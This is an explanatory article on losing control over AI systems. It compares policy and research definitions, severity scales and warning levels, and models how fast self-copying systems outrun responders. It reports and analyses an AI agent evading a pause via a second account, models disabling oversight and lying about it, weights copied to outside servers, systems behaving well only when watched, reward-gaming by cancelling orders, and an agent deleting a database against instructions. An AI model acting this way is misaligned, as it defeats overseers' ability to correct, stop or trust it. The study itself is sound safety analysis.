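# Loss of control over AI systems: how it is defined and whether it can be anticipated

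## What it means to control an AI system

Loss of control over an AI system is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Writers use the phrase for events of very different scale, from a customer-service chatbot that promises discounts against company policy to hypothetical futures in which humanity no longer decides anything important. Several large developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, address the risk in their safety policies, but the word "control" itself has had less attention. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even extensive discussions of the subject do not first establish what control is and exactly what people would lose.

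### What people can do to an AI agent

The question is most pressing for AI agents. An ordinary chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, whereas an agent pursues a task over many steps. It uses tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account, and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defines agents as systems that can also delegate parts of a task to other agents and that work with little or no human oversight.

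Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment puts such an agent in charge of its warehouse orders. Every morning the agent reads the stock counts, estimates the coming week's sales, emails purchase orders to suppliers and books lorries. The warehouse manager wants customers' orders to leave within two days without the firm tying up too much money in stock.

The easiest way for the user to steer the agent is to give it instructions. If she types that no single purchase may exceed £5,000, the agent will usually comply. But the agent also reads a lot of other text, some of which may come from people who want to harm the firm. In what security researchers call a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a website or a database, and the agent follows them against its user's intentions.

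Permissions give firmer protection because they do not depend on the agent's compliance. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from access, which means the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the system's authorisations to take particular actions, such as making a payment. If the wholesaler's bank refuses any transfer above £5,000 from the agent's account, the limit holds whatever the agent has read in its email.

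The wholesaler probably cannot retrain the model the agent runs on. The developer usually holds that power, and the results of retraining are hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Shutdown remains a last resort, but its effect is limited. It does not cancel purchase orders that have already reached suppliers, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies.

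### Control and alignment

Alignment is separate from control. A system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend, whether or not they can do anything about it.

An aligned system, meaning one that behaves as its developers and operators intend, should not resist being corrected or stopped, because nearly all of them intend to keep that ability. But people can lose control of a system that doesn't resist. For example, a warehouse agent that complies with every instruction is still out of control if the manager has lost her login, or if it sends out orders faster than anyone can check them.

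A misaligned system may stay contained. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* describe how an early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin the professor. Nobody had intended such output, so the chatbot was misaligned, but making a threat in a chat does not give a system the power to carry it out. Some researchers now work on containment directly. They monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, and they draw up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given model is unlikely to subvert the measures meant to contain it. Bengio and colleagues call this field nascent.

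Containment is hardest to judge when a system behaves well only under observation. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is home. An owner who relied on what she saw would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability of a person or organisation to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The definition excludes goals that only luck could achieve, such as winning a lottery, and outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

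They express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably attain it. Somebody is in control in general if they only choose pairs that return "yes", and in control of a particular goal if they have at least one system that returns "yes" for that goal. So people can lose control of one goal and keep control of another, even when the first is a step towards the second. If the warehouse agent breaks down, for example, the wholesaler loses control of its automated ordering but may still get the goods out by telephone.

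Control in this sense has four requirements, and the warehouse can fail each of them.

**Setting and changing goals.** The wholesaler must be able to decide what it wants and to change that decision. Suppose it decides to stop selling ovens, but a contractor who has since left built the ordering targets into the agent. If replacing the agent would cost more than the firm loses on ovens, the old goal stays in place. The firm may also be so impressed by the agent that it sets goals it cannot meet, such as promising same-day delivery when it doesn't have the lorries to provide it.

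A control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what should change, and intervening. Any of the three steps can fail. If the scanners count broken mixers as saleable stock, the agent starts with the wrong stock figures. If the counts are right but the agent mistakes one hotel chain's bulk purchase for normal weekly demand, the decision is wrong. If the agent decides correctly but the lorries come a day late, the intervention fails. Chin and colleagues give an example from 2018, when an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not accurately classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

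The warehouse contains two control loops, one inside the other. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering and observe that an AI system can act as the controller or be the process under control. The agent is both, because it controls the stock and the manager controls the agent. Whether people control the AI system depends on the manager's loop, which may have stopped working even while the agent's runs without a fault, for example because she sees a summary of its orders only once a month.

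The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, formulated in 1956, is that a controller needs a response to each kind of disturbance that might push a system off course. A heater that can handle mild weather but not a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. The warehouse agent may be technically able to find a new supplier during a port strike, but that ability is useless if its settings restrict it to the old one.

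The manager needs variety too. She can check forty purchase orders properly in a day, so if the agent sends nine hundred, her formal right to veto any of them gives her little control. The payments company Klarna had a similar problem in customer service. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later conceded that it had gone too far and resumed hiring people. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a gain in speed on routine queries and a loss of some capacity to handle unusual ones. Klarna could still notice the decline and hire again, so whatever control it had lost was recoverable.

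**Aligned subsystems.** The goals of an organisation's parts must fit the goals of the whole. If the firm scores the agent by the share of open orders that ship within two days, the agent can raise its score by cancelling orders that are hard to ship in time. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy, presumably because its training favoured answers that seemed helpful. Two parts can also work against each other even when neither is faulty on its own. If a second agent cuts prices to clear surplus mixers, sales will rise, and the ordering agent will treat the rise as demand and order more mixers.

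The last two requirements conflict. Permission to approach new suppliers would help the agent deal with the port strike, but it would also give the agent more ways to spend the firm's money badly. Every rule that restricts the agent removes some response it might later need. No set of permissions is right for all circumstances, so somebody has to keep adjusting them.

The account has weaknesses as a way of sorting incidents. Chin and colleagues accept that its categories overlap. They note that one can explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by a rubber seal that could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety, or by pressure to launch often, which is a misaligned goal. The definition is also very broad, so a person who misses a train has lost control by this definition. The account is therefore more useful for explaining why control failed than for telling dangerous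 failures from harmless ones.

It also shifts the emphasis from the machine to the people who depend on it. A wholesaler might be able to stop its agent at any time but have no employees left who could place orders by hand. It would then control the agent but have lost control of its orders, even though no AI system had taken that control away.

### Active and passive loss of control

The wholesaler without staff comes close to what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, this can happen because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because people trust the system so much that they stop checking. Competition can also push a company to delegate more than it otherwise would. Some researchers use the term gradual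 disempowerment when the same process happens across a whole economy and its institutions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that taking decisions back may be harder than handing them over. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which participants worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the fraction task, they solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Solving fractions is very different from supervising an agent, and the trials provide little evidence about skills that people have practised for years. But a manager who has spent months approving every order unread may be unable to take over the work.

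In active loss of control, the system works around or against oversight. Suppose the manager pauses the agent every night, which makes some orders late, and the agent begins to run its night-time jobs through a second account that the pause command does not reach. This can happen without any hostility to people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that nobody interrupts. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to make itself hard to switch off. A person can also cause active loss of control on purpose, by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore later commands.

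Laboratory experiments have produced simple forms of the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The instruction came close to inviting this conduct, so the result shows that models can act this way but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

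Most research on loss of control concerns the active and unintended kind, but active and passive loss of control can occur together. For example, a warehouse manager who has stopped reading the orders is less likely to notice a second account.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry dates from the early years of computing. Alan Turing expressed it in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", published only after his death. He expected that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and he referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a people who have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would rule them. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), this was the only time Turing mentioned loss of control.

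Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described control in 1948 as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), he considered what happens when the feedback comes too late. He warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. On this view, control and alignment are partial substitutes, because choosing the right goal at the start matters more when people are less able to intervene later.

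The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) that a machine which surpassed people in every intellectual activity could build still better machines. He concluded that it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. All three men argued from principle, with no AI agent to examine.

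### Four questions about any incident

Suppose that the warehouse agent sends out nine hundred mistaken orders on a Friday night, and the manager's pause command has no effect. People lose control of the agent for the weekend, but they can regain it, because the firm's technician closes the agent's email account on Monday morning, though the firm is left with some unwanted mixers. A supplier in another time zone may wonder about the orders on Saturday, two days before the manager hears of them. The event almost certainly has no historical importance, unless other firms or legislators change their conduct because of it.

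Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A system might become impossible to recall months before anyone noticed, and a failure that engineers fixed within an hour might still lead to a change in the law.

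## Definitions and scales of loss of control

The warehouse manager could not stop her agent from Friday night until Monday morning. That weekend counts as a loss of control under some definitions but falls far short under others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares existing definitions and finds no agreement among them. Some authors reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some write about losing control and others about losing oversight, and they disagree on whether the loss can be reversed.

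Stix and colleagues conclude that the meanings of "loss of control" in older industries transfer badly to AI, partly because no other industry has had to plan for a machine that might itself cause the loss of control. A driver loses control when the car turns away from the intended path. In the nuclear industry, the phrase can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or a misplaced radioactive source.

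### What each definition requires

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control narrowly. At least one general-purpose AI system, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, must operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition does not cover a stolen model that thieves run for their own purposes, because the thieves control it even though its developer does not. It also excludes a runaway system that engineers know how to shut down within an afternoon. Stix and colleagues point out that the wording leaves undecided a large set of cases in which recovery might be possible but extremely difficult and expensive.

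*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines loss of control in nearly the same words. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition gave artificial general intelligence, which can do most cognitive work as well as people, as an example of the systems it meant, whereas the 2026 definition refers only to advanced AI systems. The 2026 definition explicitly includes both passive and active loss of control, and Casper and Mindermann add that people might cause it deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

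The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which belongs to the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar. It describes the risk as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether losing one of these three abilities is enough, as when someone's agent ignores her instructions but she can still switch it off.

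Stix and colleagues argue that the rest of the Code narrows the definition. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale among the firms that build on a model. Their argument is persuasive about what developers have to assess and mitigate. But people often quote a definition without the surrounding appendix, and this one is very broad on its own.

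The broadest definition comes from a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy the task of evaluating how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour qualifies:

- acting contrary to instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that designers or operators have set
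- altering operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operating beyond the intended scope
- pursuing different goals from those that designers or operators intended
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaving unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity

The condition about harm most naturally reads as applying only to the last item, in which case a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English would meet the definition.

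A California law, Senate Bill 53, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must identify, respond to and report. How the term is defined therefore affects which incidents the authorities hear about.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) focus on the system's operator. They define loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints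 that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns about loss of control without defining it. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, with 40 members from every region of the world. The panel writes that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions. It adds that agents have already violated instructions, and that some have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid a shutdown. When the United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said there is currently no scientific guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Violating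 instructions counts as a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but not under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired.

| Definition | Reversibility | Scale | Conduct or aims of the system | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No clear path to regaining control | No minimum | No condition | Anyone's |
| Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann | No clear path to regaining control | No minimum | No condition; people may simply cede control | Humans' |
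| EU Code of Practice | No condition | Significant impact on the EU market, as for any systemic risk | No condition | Humans' |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | No condition | Potentially catastrophic consequences | Consequences nobody intended | Human overseers' |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No condition | Harm to humanity, for one of the seven behaviours only | Disobedience, different goals, subversion or unpredictable harm | Designers' and operators' |
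| IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | No minimum | Divergence from authorised constraints | The operator's |

None of the six requires the system to intend harm. The bill includes systems that pursue their own goals, but only as one of seven possibilities.

### Three test cases

In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database, the live data a running service depends on, even though its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues, who recount the case, think regaining control was simple.

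In the second case, which is hypothetical, an agent at an AI developer copies its own weights to rented servers outside the company and keeps working there. The company's engineers find and shut down one server after another, and on the fifth day no copy is left. In the third case, also hypothetical, copies of a system run on machines in so many countries that no company or government can shut them all down.

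| Definition | Database deletion | Breakout contained on the fifth day | System that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | Depends on what makes a path "clear" | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Depends on what makes a path "clear" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Only on a broad reading | Yes, if the impact is large enough | Yes, if the impact is large enough |
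| RAND | No | Yes, if the consequences could have been catastrophic | Yes, unless its makers intended the consequences |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it does what its makers wanted |
| IST | Probably not | Yes, until the fifth day | Yes, unless its operator authorised it |

The definitions differ most on the deletion. It meets the bill's definition, which requires only that the agent act against an instruction. One could argue that it also meets the Code's, because the user had lost the ability to "reliably direct" the agent. Stix and colleagues reject that reading and mention a second incident that it would also cover. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before taking irreversible steps of this kind. If such errors count as loss of control, then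 loss of control is routine.

Whether the breakout counts as a loss of control depends on when the definition is applied. On the second day, the engineers may not know how many copies exist or where they are running, and they would probably agree that they see no clear path to regaining control. By the fifth day, they can see that a path existed. If "clear" describes what people know at the time, the engineers lost control and regained it, but if it describes what was possible all along, they never lost it. The second reading is of little use to an official who must decide on the second day whether to declare an emergency.

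The definitions in the bill and from IST may not cover a system that nobody can stop if its makers intended that outcome. They might deliberately release a system with instructions to keep running whatever happened, and never build a shutdown mechanism. By continuing to run, the system would be obeying its instructions and staying within its intended scope, and it would have no shutdown mechanism to subvert. Only the last item in the bill could still apply, but behaviour that the makers planned is hardly unpredictable. IST's definition has the same difficulty, since the system would not have diverged from any constraint that its operator authorised.

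Casper and Mindermann treat deliberate release as a serious possibility. They mention existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, and report that some scientists fear some systems could become a "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". So the bill could miss one of the most serious kinds of failure, even though its definition is the broadest for small ones.

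Much the same is true of passive loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *to* AI, which is largely the passive kind, from losing control *of* AI, but their definition describes the second far better than the first. If the people in an office could no longer manage without their obedient AI agents, those agents would still not have diverged from any authorised constraint.

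### Apollo Research's three degrees

The deletion and the unstoppable system differ so much that any yes-or-no definition will look wrong for one of them. Stix and colleagues therefore propose degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to find out where the boundaries between degrees should lie.

They first kept only works that contained a scenario, either a detailed account of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause it. They then kept the forty scenarios that could reasonably fall under at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus. Twelve of these had enough detail to estimate the outcome's cost. For six, they found an existing estimate for the same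 or a very similar event, and for the other six they made a rough calculation.

Four of the twelve end in human extinction. Two concern the disruption of critical infrastructure, two concern an engineered pandemic, and the other four concern war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people, respectively.

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which depends both on stopping the system from doing more and on halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

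The graph has three regions:

- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity.

The database deletion is a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not regard as loss of control. Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded loss of control. In one of these, CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The four extinction scenarios are strict loss of control.

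To give each scenario a position on the graph, the researchers turned its estimated cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic because the scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and on a linear scale all but the largest would be crowded together. A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the cost (about 9.146) as a percentage of the logarithm of $550 trillion (about 14.740), the figure for extinction. Because every tenfold increase in cost adds only about 6.8 points, a score of 62 does not mean that an event is 62% as bad as extinction. The figure for extinction is nearly 400,000 times the boundary cost. An event that cost $23 million would score 50, and the least costly of the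 twelve scenarios scores 71.

The $1.4 billion figure comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. The assessment set a threshold of $1 billion in economic losses for cyberattacks on data, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation, but only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Because Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure, an AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would score 59 on Apollo's scale and count as a deviation, even though it would be a national-level event under the US government's threshold for attacks on infrastructure.

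A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for both axes, because the literature's scenarios contain little information about persistence. They defend this with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more, and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. But using one number for both scores makes them equal, so all twelve scenarios must lie on the graph's diagonal and the second axis adds no information.

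Two invented examples show how a brief event can score higher for persistence than a lasting one. In the first, an agent erases hospital records for an hour and then stops, and rebuilding the records costs $5 billion. In the second, copies of an agent spread to home computers all over the world and use $2 million worth of electricity, and nobody can find a way to remove them. The first event scores 66 for persistence, although it ended before anyone could respond. The second scores 43 and would count as a deviation, a category for events that are relatively easy to contain.

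The hospital example also shows that the cost of an event includes repairs, which the researchers' definition of persistence leaves out. A better version of the scale would measure persistence separately, for instance by the time and effort people need to stop the system. The researchers accept that cost may not be the perfect measure and invite others to refine it.

Because all twelve scenarios cost at least $1.4 billion, they also infer that the term "loss of control" excludes smaller events and every AI incident that had happened by the time they wrote. The absence of small events is some evidence for this, because one of the four definitions in their filter, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would have let such events through. But they had selected works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and authors with that interest have little reason to describe a minor accident. The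 absence may therefore result from how they selected the works rather than from what the term means.

Most of the works did not use the phrase "loss of control", so the review is better evidence of researchers' concerns than of their terminology. The number of extinction scenarios may also be misleading. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to put a price on, which gave those scenarios an advantage in the last round of selection.

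The three degrees are still useful as a vocabulary if people apply the descriptions and not the score. For example, if the breakout that engineers contain on the fifth day did little damage, it falls below the $1.4 billion line and counts as a deviation by severity. But it was not easy to contain, and that persistence suggests bounded loss of control. An accurate account of the incident would report both its severity and its persistence.

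### IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define five warning levels above a baseline of zero. Like the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, these describe the general situation rather than a single accident. They are meant to show policymakers and companies when to step up their precautions, and are based on seven indicators, including deception and self-preserving behaviour.

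| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research settings or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or indicators that become more frequent or sophisticated |
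| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale, or autonomous pursuit of misaligned goals with cascading effects |

On this scale, the database deletion would most naturally count as an isolated incident in real use, which is evidence for level 2. The system that nobody can stop would be evidence for level 5, at least after it had caused large-scale harm.

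The most important step is from level 3 to level 4. Ritika Verma, one of the three authors, explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the difference is whether people can, in theory, still reverse the situation. At level 3 the situation is serious, but people can intervene and correct it. At level 4 they may begin to lose that ability, possibly because a system conceals what it is doing or works against the safety mechanisms.

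Verma's question is clearer than the published criteria, and the two can give different answers. The agent in the breakout undermined its developer's safety mechanisms and operated on its own outside its intended limits, which are both level 4 criteria. But the engineers contained it, so by Verma's test the situation was still at level 3. Measurable harm is another level 4 criterion, and the deletion of a live database presumably meets it. It is unclear whether meeting one criterion is enough for level 4 or whether several must be met. If one is enough, an easily contained mishap would raise the warning level to severe.

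The paper does not take a position on the current level. It warns that systems may already be in use at scale by the time level 4 arrives, and that AI systems can act too fast for people to respond, which makes level 4 a weaker signal to intervene. Anyone who wanted time to prepare would have to start at level 2 or 3, when the evidence is still scattered incidents that people can easily dismiss as glitches.

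IST's publications also use the term in two senses. The report defines loss of control as a hypothetical state and acknowledges that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could cause it. In the *Q&A*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili described loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight that was already happening. These statements are compatible only if the report means the end state and Tkeshelashvili means the process leading to it. A reader who missed the difference could conclude either that control was already eroding or that the whole danger was hypothetical.

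### Where to set the threshold

The usual objection to broad definitions is that they cause false alarms. If "loss of control" covers both an unwanted purchase and the end of humanity, a minister learns almost nothing from a report that it has occurred. Stix and colleagues fear that false alarms will make people sceptical of the whole subject and lead them to treat it as remote and speculative, though they do not show that this has happened. The worry is still reasonable, particularly because the vaguest definition they found is in a bill that might become law.

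A definition of loss of control is too narrow if it requires that nobody can ever regain control, because people could then be sure it had happened only when there was nothing left to do. If the result were extinction, nobody would be left to identify it. Bengio and colleagues call a more general form of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

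A narrow definition also affects how people interpret the evidence. Casper and Mindermann judge that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, although they describe growing evidence that AI systems can undermine control and sometimes try to. Their judgement is reasonable under their definition. Someone who used the bill's definition could conclude from the same evidence that loss of control happens all the time, while disagreeing with them about very little except what the term means.

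Much of this dispute arises because people want one definition for two purposes. The first is to collect information. For this purpose, a false alarm takes up perhaps only a few hours of an engineer's time and an official's attention, and minor incidents can reveal a weakness before it matters. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, but they call some of them possible "canaries in the coal mine". There is reason to report deviations whether or not they are called loss of control.

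The other purpose is to trigger an emergency response, where a false alarm could do serious harm. For example, shutting down a service that hospitals rely on may endanger patients. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off such a response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition with criteria for detection, and that governments consider requiring reports of AI risks and incidents.

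A wide reporting duty can coexist with a narrow emergency threshold, but that threshold should not require the loss of control to be irreversible, because nobody can establish that in time. On the second day of the breakout, the engineers could not have known whether they would eventually stop the system, but they knew that they could not stop it then and that it was still acquiring servers. Those two facts would have been enough to justify calling for help while it could still make a difference.

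Another objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. Before the Replit agent deleted the database, it had presumably followed many of its user's instructions. But if it was liable to ignore any of them, the user had never been able to direct it reliably, and the deletion only revealed this. The UN panel points out that nothing guarantees an agent will obey, which suggests that the same may be true of many agents now in use.

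The objection holds for some abilities but not others. The Replit user may never have been able to direct the agent reliably, but could evidently still regain control after the deletion. In the breakout, by contrast, the company could have switched its agent off the day before it copied itself but not the day after, which is a loss in the ordinary sense of the word. It therefore helps to ask which ability people had beforehand and whether they had ever tested it.

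The answer changes where an investigator should look. If the user could never direct the coding agent reliably, the decisive mistake came before the agent did anything wrong, when someone gave it the power to alter live data. In other cases there may be no single mistake. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which people may already be on course for a disaster although no damage has appeared, and nobody can say exactly when they lost control.

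## When control can no longer be regained

A car travels at 30 metres per second, or about 108 kilometres an hour, towards a lorry that has stopped across the road. The driver takes a moment to react, and the car keeps its speed until she brakes. The total distance it needs to stop is

v·t + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the car. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7.5 m/s², the car covers 30 metres before she brakes and 60 metres while she brakes, which makes 90 metres. If she first sees the lorry from 80 metres away, she will hit it. At that moment the collision is still more than three seconds off, nobody is hurt and the brakes are in perfect order.

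The point of no return is the time after which no available action can restore control, whether or not harm has occurred. In this case, the car reached that point 90 metres from the lorry, a third of a second before the driver saw anything.

Whether control can be regained depends largely on which actions are available. An automatic brake that reacts in a fifth of a second would stop the same car in 66 metres, and a driver with an empty adjacent lane could steer round the lorry. Earlier choices matter too, since at half the speed the car would need only 30 metres to stop. This is because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

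### The viability kernel

Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded, extends this reasoning to any system that someone is trying to keep within limits. Its central concept is the viability kernel. Aubin (2011), in *Viability Theory*, uses the term for the starting states from which at least one course of events stays within the limits for ever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it for control engineering in a form equivalent to this:

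X_V = { x : some controller u keeps φ(x, u, t) outside X_F at every time t }

Here *x* is the system's present state, and a controller *u* is a rule that picks an action in each state. φ(x, u, t) is the state the system reaches at time *t* if it starts from *x* and follows *u*, and X_F is the set of failure states. For the car, the state consists of its speed and its distance from the lorry, and failure means reaching the lorry while still moving.

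Checking that a system has not failed yet isn't enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the states that satisfy every safety constraint from the smaller set that is safe given the limits of the control system. At 80 metres the car satisfies the constraint because it has not touched the lorry, but it is outside the smaller set. Massiani and colleagues note that a system fails within a finite time once it leaves the kernel, but that time may be three seconds or three hundred years.

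In simple cases a computer can find the kernel by elimination. The robotics paper *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) starts with every combination of state and action that avoids immediate failure, then removes any that lead to a state with no safe action left. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until a round removes nothing. The states it rules out are like a chess position in which a player still has legal moves but every one of them ends in checkmate.

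People can lose control for a while without the system leaving the kernel. In the warehouse, for example, closing the agent's email account would have restored control at any time that weekend. The kernel is an optimistic standard, because it requires only that such an action exists, and people may not find it or agree to take it.

### A deadline set by doubling

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that an AI system copies itself to outside computers without permission, and that the number of copies doubles every *d* hours:

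N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the number of copies at the start and N(t) the number after *t* hours. If responders can handle at most *C* copies, they have to act before N(t) reaches C. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the time they have:

T = d · log₂(C/N₀)

With ten copies at the start, a doubling time of six hours and a capacity of 1,000 copies, the number can double about 6.6 times before it exceeds the capacity. That gives the responders about 40 hours.

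| Copies the responders can handle | Doublings available | Time if copies double every 6 hours | Time if copies double every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 60 hours | 120 hours |

Increasing a response team's capacity tenfold allows only 3.3 more doublings, or 20 hours at the faster rate, before the copies exceed what the team can handle, regardless of its original size. Halving the rate of spread doubles the total time available. A government with a limited budget might therefore gain more from measures that slow copying than from a larger response team.

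A fixed capacity is a simplification, since a real team would probably shut copies down at a steady rate. With a doubling time of six hours, 1,000 copies produce about 116 new ones an hour, so a team that removes 116 an hour keeps the number level. At that rate, a team that starts when there are 900 copies removes them all in about 20 hours, but if it starts at 1,100, there are about 2,000 after the same time.

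In either case, the count changes by only about a dozen during the first hour, so an observer could easily confuse an outbreak that is ending with one the team can no longer contain. Crossing the boundary at 1,000 triggers no alarm and causes no visible damage, and the copies may not have harmed anyone yet. The doubling eventually stops because the copies run out of suitable computers, as the measured growth of early computer worms shows.

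### Kokotajlo's date of takeover

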